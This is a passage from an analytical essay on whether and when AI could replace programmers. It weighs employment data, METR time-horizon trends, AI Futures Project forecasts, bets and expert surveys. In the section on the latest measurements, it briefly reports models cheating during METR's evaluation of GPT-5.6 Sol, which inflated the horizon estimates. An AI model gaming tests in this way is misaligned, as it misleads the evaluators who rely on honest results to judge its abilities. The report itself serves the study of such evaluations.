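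The strongest employment evidence that AI is reducing demand for programmers is the fall in employment among young workers, whom slower hiring would hit hardest. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen examined US payroll records in a 2025 study. As Stevens summarises it, employment of early-career workers in occupations highly exposed to AI fell sharply relative to older workers, while employment of experienced workers stayed broadly stable. Among software developers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) also cites a study of job posts that found a weaker market for junior software roles.

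AI is a plausible cause, because junior developers often get small, clearly described tasks, and agents are good at those. But any slowdown in hiring would produce the same age pattern, since people starting a career need to be hired and experienced people already have jobs. There were several other reasons for a slowdown. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates from near zero in early 2022 to more than 5% by mid-2023, which made it expensive to finance companies that weren't yet profitable. Many technology companies had overhired during the pandemic. From 2022, a US tax rule made companies spread the deduction for software development over several years.

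Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to separate these causes by comparing more and less exposed occupations within the same company. This accounts for problems that affect a whole company equally, such as a fall in sales, but not for overhiring in one occupation, as when a company hired too many programmers in 2021 but the right number of accountants. AI probably explains part of the fall in hiring, but nobody has shown how much. Even if AI explains the whole fall, companies may have handed junior developers' tasks to senior developers using agents, which would not be role replacement.

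### Why employment can rise while customers stop hiring

Cheaper software can lead customers to order more of it, so the number of programmers can increase even while some customers stop hiring programmers. Suppose 1,000 customers each order one program a year, and each program takes a programmer 200 hours. If each programmer works 2,000 hours a year, the customers' orders employ 100 programmers. Now suppose agents halve the time per program, and prices fall.

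| | Customers using only a model | Programs ordered from programmers | Hours per program | Programmers employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 0 | 1,000 | 200 | 100 |
| Some replacement, strong new demand | 300 | 2,200 | 100 | 110 |
| No replacement, weaker new demand | 0 | 1,800 | 100 | 90 |
| Some replacement, strong new demand, high interest rates | 300 | 1,760 | 100 | 88 |

In the second row, 300 of the original customers switch to working with a model alone, but lower prices bring programmers 1,500 new customers, and employment rises by 10%. In the third row, nobody switches, but only 800 new customers appear, and employment falls by 10%. The last row is the same as the second except that high interest rates cut orders to programmers by a fifth. Employment falls by 12%, almost the same as in the third row, even though no customers replaced their programmers there.

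The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly customers respond to price. If the elasticity is *ε*, halving the price multiplies orders by 2^*ε*. Each order now takes half as many hours, so employment is multiplied by 2^(*ε* − 1) if every customer still uses a programmer. Employment therefore rises by about 15% if the elasticity is 1.2 and falls by about 13% if it is 0.8.

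Narayanan and Kapoor believe that demand for software is highly elastic. They note that programming employment in the US grew from almost nothing in 1950 to millions of jobs as software became easier to write. This supports their view, although computers also became much cheaper over those decades, which increased the need for programmers too. But more demand for software creates more demand for programmers only if customers still need programmers to get it. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that customers do, for the reasons they give about deciding and delivering, so they can't use rising demand for software to prove it.

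Employment statistics also leave out customers who would never have hired a programmer. If the clinic's manager had planned to keep phoning patients but got a working program from a model instead, the model would have done a programmer's whole job without any programmer losing work.

A more direct measure would be how many customers get software without paying anyone to write it. Malo and colleagues report a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, with 1,719 responses from 97 countries, in which 32% said their organisation had decided against at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. Purchased software still gained share in US business investment, so customers building their own software had not visibly reduced total spending on purchased software. The survey also doesn't establish who built the software. If a company's own programmers built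 a tool with agents, a software vendor lost a sale, but the company may now need more of its programmers' time to maintain the tool.

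## Extrapolating from the length of tasks models can do

Employment and spending figures describe the past, so they can't show when models could do a programmer's whole job. The trend people most often extrapolate comes from METR, which ran the timed experiments with developers. METR tracks the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, researchers, engineers and businesspeople constantly repost METR's chart of this trend, usually to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

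### How METR measures a time horizon

METR describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeed. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks. An agent then attempts each task six times, generally with the same instructions as the people.

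Agents tend to fail more often on longer tasks. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict an agent's chance of success from the length of the task. One way to write the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k),

where t is the time the task takes a person, H is the agent's 50% time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. The 80% time horizon is the length at which the chance is 80%, which works out as H × (1/4)^(1/k). With an H of 40 hours and a k of 0.86, for example, the 80% horizon is about 8 hours.

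A 40-hour horizon means that an agent succeeds in about half its attempts at tasks that take people 40 hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Their chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on those with mixed results, a customer whose first attempt failed had only about a one-in-six chance of success on a second attempt at the same task.

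### The latest measurements

Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and others at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They estimated the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, at about 50 minutes, and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

Progress has been faster since then. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about 5 hours, Cotra guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would stay below about 40 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Within weeks METR, where Cotra now works, estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR published an update in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth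 of Human Work*, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

These figures are much less certain than the chart's smooth line makes them look. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. From May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, but their lengths are estimates, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

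Cheating by models adds to the uncertainty. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it estimated a horizon of about 11 hours if it counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Metavert reports that METR considered none of these numbers robust.

The estimated growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Whether METR's longest tasks went to its fastest people remains untested. If they did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and horizons have been growing even faster than estimated.

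A doubling doesn't always represent the same amount of progress, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for them than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth took little improvement in the models, but the best models passed 30 minutes long ago.

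### Turning the trend into dates

If the doubling time stays constant, the time needed to reach a target is

years = (doubling time in months / 12) × log₂(target horizon / present horizon).

Suppose the best models now have a 50% horizon of 40 hours and an 80% horizon of 8 hours. The 40 hours is METR's approximate result for Astra, and the 8 hours is assumed, as in the example above. If a month's work is 160 hours, the 80% horizon must double log₂(160/8), or about 4.3, times to reach a month. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes 1.3 years. The table counts from 20 November 2026, when METR published its update.

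| Target | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week's work, 50% success | 0 | Already reached | Already reached |
| A month's work, 50% success | 2.0 | June 2027 | January 2028 |
| A week's work, 80% success | 2.3 | July 2027 | March 2028 |
| A month's work, 80% success | 4.3 | March 2028 | May 2029 |

The dates for a month's work run from June 2027 to May 2029, depending on the reliability required and the pace of progress. If the present 80% horizon is really 4 hours, the 80% dates move back by one doubling time. If the present horizons are off by a factor of 2.3, the dates shift by about four months at the fast pace and eight at the slow one.

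*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January update, gives a reason to take the slow pace seriously. It attributes the recent speed to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. AI companies have been rapidly increasing the share of their computing power that they devote to it. The analysis predicts that task lengths will grow more slowly in 2026 or 2027, once that share is already large. The November figures show no slowdown yet.

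### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, has built a more elaborate model to predict when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines this as an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project's earlier milestone, the "superhuman coder" in AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, was similar but somewhat more demanding. That AI had to do the best human coder's job on AI research tasks, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies.

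The forecasting model is based on effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The forecasters originally chose a time horizon that an Automated Coder would have, then estimated how much effective compute it would take to reach it. But nobody knows which horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would. Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling of the horizon will come faster than the last. The project therefore added two other methods, based on the leading AI company's revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

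In a simple version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo estimated in August that programmers at these companies work twice as fast with AI (an uplift of 2), that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Going from 2 to 20 takes log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)), or about 4.2 doublings, which gives May 2028. Kokotajlo also considered METR's developer trials, which suggest an uplift of at most 1.2, and a survey of Anthropic's staff, which suggests 4. Starting from 1.2 gives May 2029, and starting from 4 gives September 2027.

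Each forecaster weighted the three methods and then adjusted the result. Their August forecasts assume that AI companies go as fast as is technically possible:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

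Kokotajlo took some confidence from the three methods' close agreement, but had also chosen the inputs to all three. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have subconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views. Lifland pushed the date later to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. A similar adjustment Lifland had made to the AI 2027 model now looks wise.

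The forecasts have moved a lot in a short time. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the AI 2027 model had. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 back to mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). New measurements accounted for part of the change, but Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Opus 4.6 to lower the estimated 80% horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one. At Kokotajlo's doubling time of four months, that judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

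In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecast again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. A company would rather rely on such a system alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They treat automated coding as an earlier step, so their forecast implies an Automated Coder in 2027 or sooner.

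The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Google, by contrast, found no significant acceleration in its own research. The November revision therefore depends heavily on an uncertain estimate about a single company.

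Even a correct forecast of when an Automated Coder will arrive wouldn't give the date of role replacement. The definition compares a company that has only AI with one that has only human engineers. A company could prefer the AI to its engineers and still keep them if the two worked better together than either did alone. The people who want the software in this comparison are themselves researchers and engineers, who can describe it in technical terms, read the code and tell when a result looks wrong. The clinic's manager can do none of this and can't spend as much on computing.

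On the other hand, the clinic's program is far simpler than the software used to train a leading AI model. A model could serve many small customers long before it could take over all the coding at Anthropic. Customers might therefore be able to do without programmers either before or after the Automated Coder date.

### From clean tasks to real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR warns that they are "much 'cleaner' than real economically valuable labor". Its original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and it later found that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. The task lengths are also based on how long people new to each project took, so an eight-hour task is closer to eight hours of work by a new freelancer than by someone who already knows the project.

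Passing the tests may not be enough even for programmers. Maintainers of public projects rejected half of the code changes that had passed the SWE-bench tests, because of poor quality or broken conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). If reviewers rejected the same share of passing work on METR's tasks, a success rate of 50% would become 25%. That adjustment is too large for some customers, since the clinic's manager wouldn't reject a program for breaking a project's naming rules. But poor code could still cause trouble when the clinic next asks for a change.

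Some tasks in the November update require judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Few customers need either skill, but an implementer often has to decide what matters when no automatic test can settle it, as the clinic's programmer did with the late fee.

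*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. Naam's figures imply that agents at OpenAI reached 80% success only on work that would take a person about 12 minutes, and agents at Google only on work that would take about 9. For the same models, estimates based on METR's tasks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam reconstructed those longer estimates from the models' scores on an index of general capabilities, not from direct measurements by METR, so the ratios are rough.

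If models' horizons are always 33 times shorter on real work, they will reach each level about five doublings later, which is a year and a half at the fast pace and three years at the slow one. Starting from 12 minutes instead of 8 hours, models would be able to do a week's work with an 80% success rate between March 2029 and May 2031. Some evidence for a fixed delay comes from METR, which found similar exponential trends in other fields, with horizons at different levels. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. If that continues, the calculation is too optimistic whatever the starting point.

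Four months of data is too little to establish a slower trend, and Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks may have been impossible. The staff of an AI company also probably give agents harder work than a clinic would. Still, the data come from tasks that people wanted done, so they deserve more weight than a more precise benchmark result would.

### Reliability and rounds

A customer who pays for a program would want better than a 50% chance that it works. On the curve used for the table, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours reaches 95% success only on tasks of about 1.3 hours, and 99% on tasks of about 12 minutes. These are extrapolations, and METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more short tasks. But human programmers don't succeed 99% of the time either. METR's task lengths leave out the people who failed, and ErnestScribbler found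 that accounting for those failures raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

A customer can also report a failure and get it fixed, which METR's measure doesn't allow for, so it's hard to say what length of task a project like the clinic's corresponds to. METR doesn't count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because separate people could solve them. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals another problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. The clinic's rounds resemble this, since one round's change caused the next round's fault. But the manager also tried the program after each round and supplied new information, which nobody does during METR's tasks.

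Suppose the clinic's program takes a freelancer 20 hours, in five rounds of 4 hours each. For the same agent, the curve gives a 64% chance of success if the work counts as one 20-hour task. If it counts as five independent 4-hour tasks, the agent has an 88% chance of success on each but only about a 52% chance of success on all five. If the manager gets half of the failed rounds repaired, that rises to 73%. So extra rounds can make a project harder or easier than its total length suggests, depending on whether the customer notices faults and the agent can fix them, which the time horizon doesn't measure.

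The best reply is that the need for correction has been falling too, since the stronger models in SWE-Together needed fewer corrections. A longer horizon may therefore be a sign of better work with customers, even though METR doesn't test that directly. But the reduction was modest, so horizons can double several times without removing the need for a customer who notices what is wrong. A model doesn't have to eliminate corrections to replace a programmer, though. The clinic's manager was satisfied after five rounds with a human programmer, and might accept five with a model if it fixed the problems the manager reported.

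## Bets, surveys and public predictions

Some people have predicted that AI would take over programming by 2025, others by the 2040s, and others that it never would. These predictions differ less than they seem to, because some are about who writes the code, some about whether customers still need a programmer, and some about the number of jobs.

### Ten thousand lines without a bug

One well-known forecast comes close to describing role replacement. In May 2022, Elon Musk said he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the breadth and reliability of human intelligence, by 2029. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* (Marcus, 2022), Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and a prominent critic of current AI methods, offered Musk a $100,000 bet against it and listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029. One was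 to "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines", either from a specification in ordinary language or "by interactions with a non-expert user". Gluing together existing libraries wouldn't count.

Musk would win if AI managed three of the five tasks. These also included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and answering questions about a novel. According to Marcus and Wadhwa (2022), the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake and others followed, raising it to $500,000 within days. A week after the offer, Marcus had not heard from Musk.

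An AI could meet this criterion without ever talking to a non-expert user like the clinic's manager, because a written specification would also do. In other ways the criterion is much stricter than a customer would be. Suppose a good programmer leaves one fault in every 1,000 lines, and faults occur independently. A program of 10,000 lines would then have ten faults on average, and the chance of having none would be e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. For a 90% chance of none, the programmer could leave only one fault in about 95,000 lines. Few human programmers would pass, yet customers accept their software. The clinic's program might not qualify for the test, since it is short and mostly connects a calendar to a text-messaging service.

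The forecasting site Manifold has a market titled *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code*. Its creator dropped the strict wording because they considered "bug-free" silly and impossible to test. In July 2025 the market put the chance of success by the end of 2029 at 80%. The title also leaves out the non-expert user, so the market mainly forecasts coding from a specification. An AI researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) chose nearly the same milestone as Marcus, 10,000 lines that are all correct, and said that an AI capable of this could rewrite most of PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models.

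In early 2026, agents wrote whole web browsers and compilers from precise specifications, though not perfectly, so program length is no longer the obstacle. Reliability is still a problem, since the best agent in Wang and colleagues' staged tests completed only about half of the features. Marcus's forecast about code therefore has not been proved wrong, and it has three years left.

Marcus reused the criterion in a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December 2024, lists ten tasks, including the one about code. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Judged by the stakes alone, Brundage's side is worth taking only for someone at least about 91% sure of winning (20/22).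 The odds reflect Brundage's confidence, and the two men ask readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from them.

The bet is still open, and a panel of judges will decide it. Its result may be weak evidence about programmers, because the list also includes Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries. Even if AI wrote flawless software for every customer, Brundage could lose because it failed at the books, the screenplays and one other task. He could also win if AI failed at the code, since the bet permits two failures. The judges may also allow about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task, which is far beyond a clinic's budget.

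Forecasts on Metaculus show how much the list matters. In January 2025, on the question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. But on a related question, they gave a 96% chance that AI would achieve more than two of Marcus's proposed milestones before 2030. The Metaculus community therefore expected AI to do most of what Marcus had originally listed, but still expected Brundage to lose the bet.

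### Early guesses, from two years to never

Matt Welsh's essay *The End of Programming*, published in Communications of the ACM in January 2023, made the idea popular among programmers. Welsh expected AI to write all programs, with people supervising at best, and trained models to eventually replace most programs. The essay gave no year. Welsh was then running a start-up that made AI tools for software teams, so the forecast was good for business. Much of the first prediction has come true for programmers who use agents, but the second mostly hasn't, because agents still produce ordinary programs.

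In an online forum discussion prompted by the essay, one participant suggested that AI might make programming obsolete in under five years, but later explained that this meant a risk worth taking seriously, not a better than even chance. Another compared programmers to the librarians who turned people's questions into search commands before search engines let people type the questions themselves. The participant thought programmers might likewise turn out to be intermediaries between a person who wants a feature and the finished software. On this view, the programmer's role could be replaced, whereas Welsh still expected people to supervise.

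In the forum's discussion of GPT-4 in 2023, the estimates varied more:

- A programmer with almost 40 years' experience expected AI to do a junior developer's work in two to three years, and expected to be mostly obsolete in six, or perhaps ten for niche work.
- Another experienced programmer would have been very surprised to see their own skills become substantially obsolete within five years, and somewhat surprised to see it within ten.
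- A third thought AI would speed up coding soon, but that it would probably take decades to move up to planning and design.
- A fourth answered "never!"

The commenter said programming would "never" become an unskilled job, because humans wouldn't be doing the unskilled part. That is compatible with customers doing without programmers next year, even though "never" sounds like the most sceptical answer.

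The estimate for junior work, which was for 2025 and 2026, was roughly right about writing code, since agents now handle many of the small, clearly described tasks that juniors used to get. It was less accurate about the job as a whole, because a junior developer also learns how a particular company works. The "decades" estimate already looks too long for planning, because coding agents now plan routinely, though not always well. The estimates of five to ten years can't be fully judged until 2028 to 2033.

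Some participants called programming "AGI-complete", meaning that any AI able to do it could also do practically all other intellectual work. In their view, AI would therefore take over programming at about the same time as everything else, with no earlier success to serve as a warning. This view has some merit, since a programmer may need to understand accounting in one project and medicine in the next. But an AI can write the program a customer needs without being able to write every program. Kevin Roose got several small tools from a model in 2025, when models were still a long way from doing every office job. One participant in the 2023 discussion pointed out that "computer programming" covers very different tasks, and expected AI to take them over gradually and at different rates. The evidence so far fits that expectation better. The argument from general intelligence may still hold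 for the hardest software, where the implementer has to understand a whole organisation.

### What AI researchers and forecasters expect

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One question was when an AI, given a set of specifications, could build from scratch a website that processes payments, including the secure payment system, "without more input from humans". Each respondent answered questions about only four of the 39 tasks, so about 250 people gave estimates for this one. Each estimate consisted of three probabilities paired with years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave a 50% chance by 2028.

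This forecast is about writing code from a complete specification, with no customer to satisfy. The task counts as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could get an AI to do it within a year. AI has very probably passed that milestone already, since current agents complete larger jobs than an ordinary payment site, so the researchers were probably a little too cautious. Their forecast also doesn't cover most of what the clinic's programmer did.

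Small changes in the survey's questions led to very different answers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the 50% date was 2116, even though occupations consist of tasks. Grace and colleagues can't explain the 69-year gap. For the question about every task, the 50% date was 34 years away when respondents were asked for the probability by a given year, but only 17 years away when others were asked for the year at a given probability. Any single year from such a survey, including 2028 for the payment site, is therefore much less precise than it looks.

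Respondents also named an occupation they thought would be among the last that machines could take over. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers. This category includes far more than programming. The respondents work in it themselves, so they may know its difficulties best, or they may just find it hard to imagine a machine doing their job.

A follow-up survey in 2024, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd reports that AI had already solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. Forecasts about replacing programmers aren't necessarily 28 years too late as well, because a mathematical proof has a clear standard of success and needs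 no customer. But this error is a good reason not to be reassured when AI researchers predict a distant date.

The most recent large panel considered a milestone that is too broad, the opposite problem from the payment-site question. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey from April and May that asked when a commercial AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave 2047.

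Those years assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such an AI exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. For the overall chance to be 50%, the probability on that assumption has to be 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. The experts' medians were 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the overall date would fall around 2057. Programmers could be replaced sooner, because an AI that could do all their work but was a poor lawyer would fail the definition, and the clinic doesn't need an implementer who beats nine professionals in ten.

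The same panel also predicted when METR's 80% time horizon for software tasks would reach eight hours. The median was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. For the end of 2026, all the groups expected a horizon of three to four hours. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, before the survey had closed. If that figure then doubled every 3.6 months, METR's latest estimate of the pace, it would have reached eight hours in early October, more than a year before the superforecasters' median date.

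AI companies' employees expect faster change. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked people how much of their own job AI could do by 2030. More than half of Anthropic's staff said 80% or more, but only 5% of US workers did. The staff see new models early, but they also profit if the company's products succeed, and many have jobs that are unusually easy for AI. If AI did 80% of a job, a person would still have to do the other 20%. By Brooks's arithmetic, that person could work five times as fast, so a company might need fewer people, though the customer would still need one of them.

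### What company leaders predicted

The heads of AI companies have made the most quoted forecasts, usually with a deadline of a year or two. Several deadlines have passed.

| Forecast | Made | Subject | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk: AI "smarter than any one human" | April 2024 | All intellectual work | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI: the first agents may "join the workforce" | January 2025 | Use by companies | End of 2025 | Disputed |
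| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta: an AI that is "a sort of midlevel engineer" | January 2025 | Writing code | End of 2025 | Partly right |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic: AI writes "90 percent of the code" | March 2025 | Writing code | September 2025 | Missed, but later true at some companies |
| Amodei: AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs | May 2025 | Employment | 2026 to 2030 | Open |
| Amodei: AI does "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do | January 2026 | The whole job | January 2027 | Not met so far |

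Amodei's forecast about code is the best known. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve. Amodei added that a programmer would still have to specify what the program should do and make the main design decisions, though people often quote the forecast as a prediction that programmers would disappear. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the 90% forecast as missed, which is correct for software in general. At Google DeepMind, AI was writing more than 90% of the code by September 2026, a year after the deadline, though people still directed most of the changes.

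In January 2026 Amodei went further and told the World Economic Forum that models might be six to twelve months from doing "most, maybe all" of software engineers' work from end to end. This prediction covers the whole job, though mainly at software companies whose staff can describe a problem in technical terms and check the answer. The twelve-month deadline is a month away. Google DeepMind's figures and the failures in Epoch AI's November test suggest that Amodei was too optimistic about "all". "Most" is harder to judge, because there is no agreed way to measure what share of a job a model can do.

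Anthropic has also predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* says the company meant a system more skilled than the most capable humans and able to work by itself for days or weeks, "asking for clarification as necessary". Such a system could certainly replace the clinic's programmer. No public model comes close to that standard yet, so this forecast will probably miss its deadline too.

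Musk's forecast covered far more than programming. In *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, Marcus quotes an interview in which Musk expected AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", and offers to bet against it. *2025 in AI predictions* judges a similar statement by Musk mostly false, but notes that it is hard to score because AI's abilities are uneven: a model that solves problems no mathematician could may still do worse than a junior office worker at other work.

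Despite these misses, company leaders are not always far off. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders promise in six months arrives in six to 18 months. The 90% forecast fits this rule if Google DeepMind is the test, because AI reached 90% there no later than 18 months after Amodei spoke. Stretching the January forecast by the same factor would move its latest date to January 2029, but that would be a guess because Todd's rule comes mostly from progress that benchmarks and revenue can measure.

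AI Forecast Ledger is much harsher and counts only one of five settled forecasts as correct. It collects the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be extreme, and relies partly on AI models to check its verdicts. For example, it marks Altman's forecast as missed, although Altman said only that agents "may" join the workforce and materially change companies' output, and many programmers did start using agents in 2025. Todd, who writes a newsletter about AGI and had made some of the forecasts being scored, may have been too generous.

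Predicting early dates helps AI company leaders raise money and sell coding agents, but these leaders also know about unreleased models. Outsiders can't tell how much of a bold forecast comes from that knowledge and how much from those incentives, so the leaders' past accuracy is a better guide than their confidence.

### How the sceptics have done

Sceptics have been more accurate about products and jobs than about what models can do. In the 2022 letter to Musk, Marcus guaranteed that Tesla would not ship cars able to drive themselves everywhere that year or the next, and it didn't. Marcus also predicted that no single system would do more than four of the ten tasks in the Brundage bet by the end of 2025, which was probably right, though no panel has ruled on it. But Marcus dismissed as "pure fantasy" a July 2025 prediction of rapid progress in mathematics by Eric Schmidt, Google's former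 chief executive. Todd names Schmidt as one of the few people who foresaw that progress.

*My AI Predictions for 2027* has a similarly mixed record. It predicted that AI would stay on task much longer without supervision, especially in simple and well-specified work, and that people would talk more about AI "code rot". Agents have become more persistent, and in the tests of repeated changes, their code did get messier. It also predicted that AI would not make important scientific breakthroughs by the end of 2027, except by accident, but results in mathematics proved this wrong more than a year before that deadline.

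Some sceptical forecasts can't be scored. Narayanan and Kapoor's "won't" has no deadline, so only a clear case of replacement could count against it. Even then, they could answer that the customer had become a kind of engineer. A forecast that programmers will disappear "eventually" can't be scored either, because no amount of waiting can refute it. Sceptics also have an interest in what they predict, even if they have less money at stake. Marcus is known for doubting AI and writes books about its limits. Programmers who predict that customers will always need programmers have an interest too, because their own jobs depend on the answer.

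A writer at Epoch AI made a more useful kind of forecast by choosing tasks from their own job and predicting when AI would do them well enough for the writer to use the results. The writer gave AI a 5% chance of being able to turn a dataset into an article worth publishing, with two rounds of staff comments, by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by late 2028 or early 2029. This is closer to the clinic's situation than the larger surveys are, because the person who wants the work decides whether it is acceptable and gives feedback. However, the writer is an expert on the subject and could point out errors that an ordinary customer would miss. Similar forecasts from people who order software but can't program would be very useful.

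### Why the dates are so far apart

Two people who agree about how fast models are improving could still give dates decades apart, partly because they disagree about how reliable the software must be. Under Marcus's wording, the code must be reliably bug-free, while under the Manifold market's it need only be "reasonably" bug-free. A shop owner who wants a stock list would accept the second standard, but a hospital that wants software to calculate drug doses would want something closer to the first.

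Forecasters may also have different software in mind. The payment site is a familiar product with thousands of examples to copy, and Amodei was talking about engineers at technology companies. A forecaster thinking of small tools can reasonably say that replacement has begun, while one thinking of a bank's payment network can expect it to take another twenty years.

Forecasters often don't say who will check the result. Amodei's forecast about the share of code written by AI assumed a programmer would remain in charge of the design, and Epoch AI's forecast assumed an expert would read each draft. If the customer has to check the software alone, the model must either make few mistakes that the customer can't see or catch those mistakes itself. That delays replacement by however long models take to learn to do this, and no survey has collected estimates of that delay.

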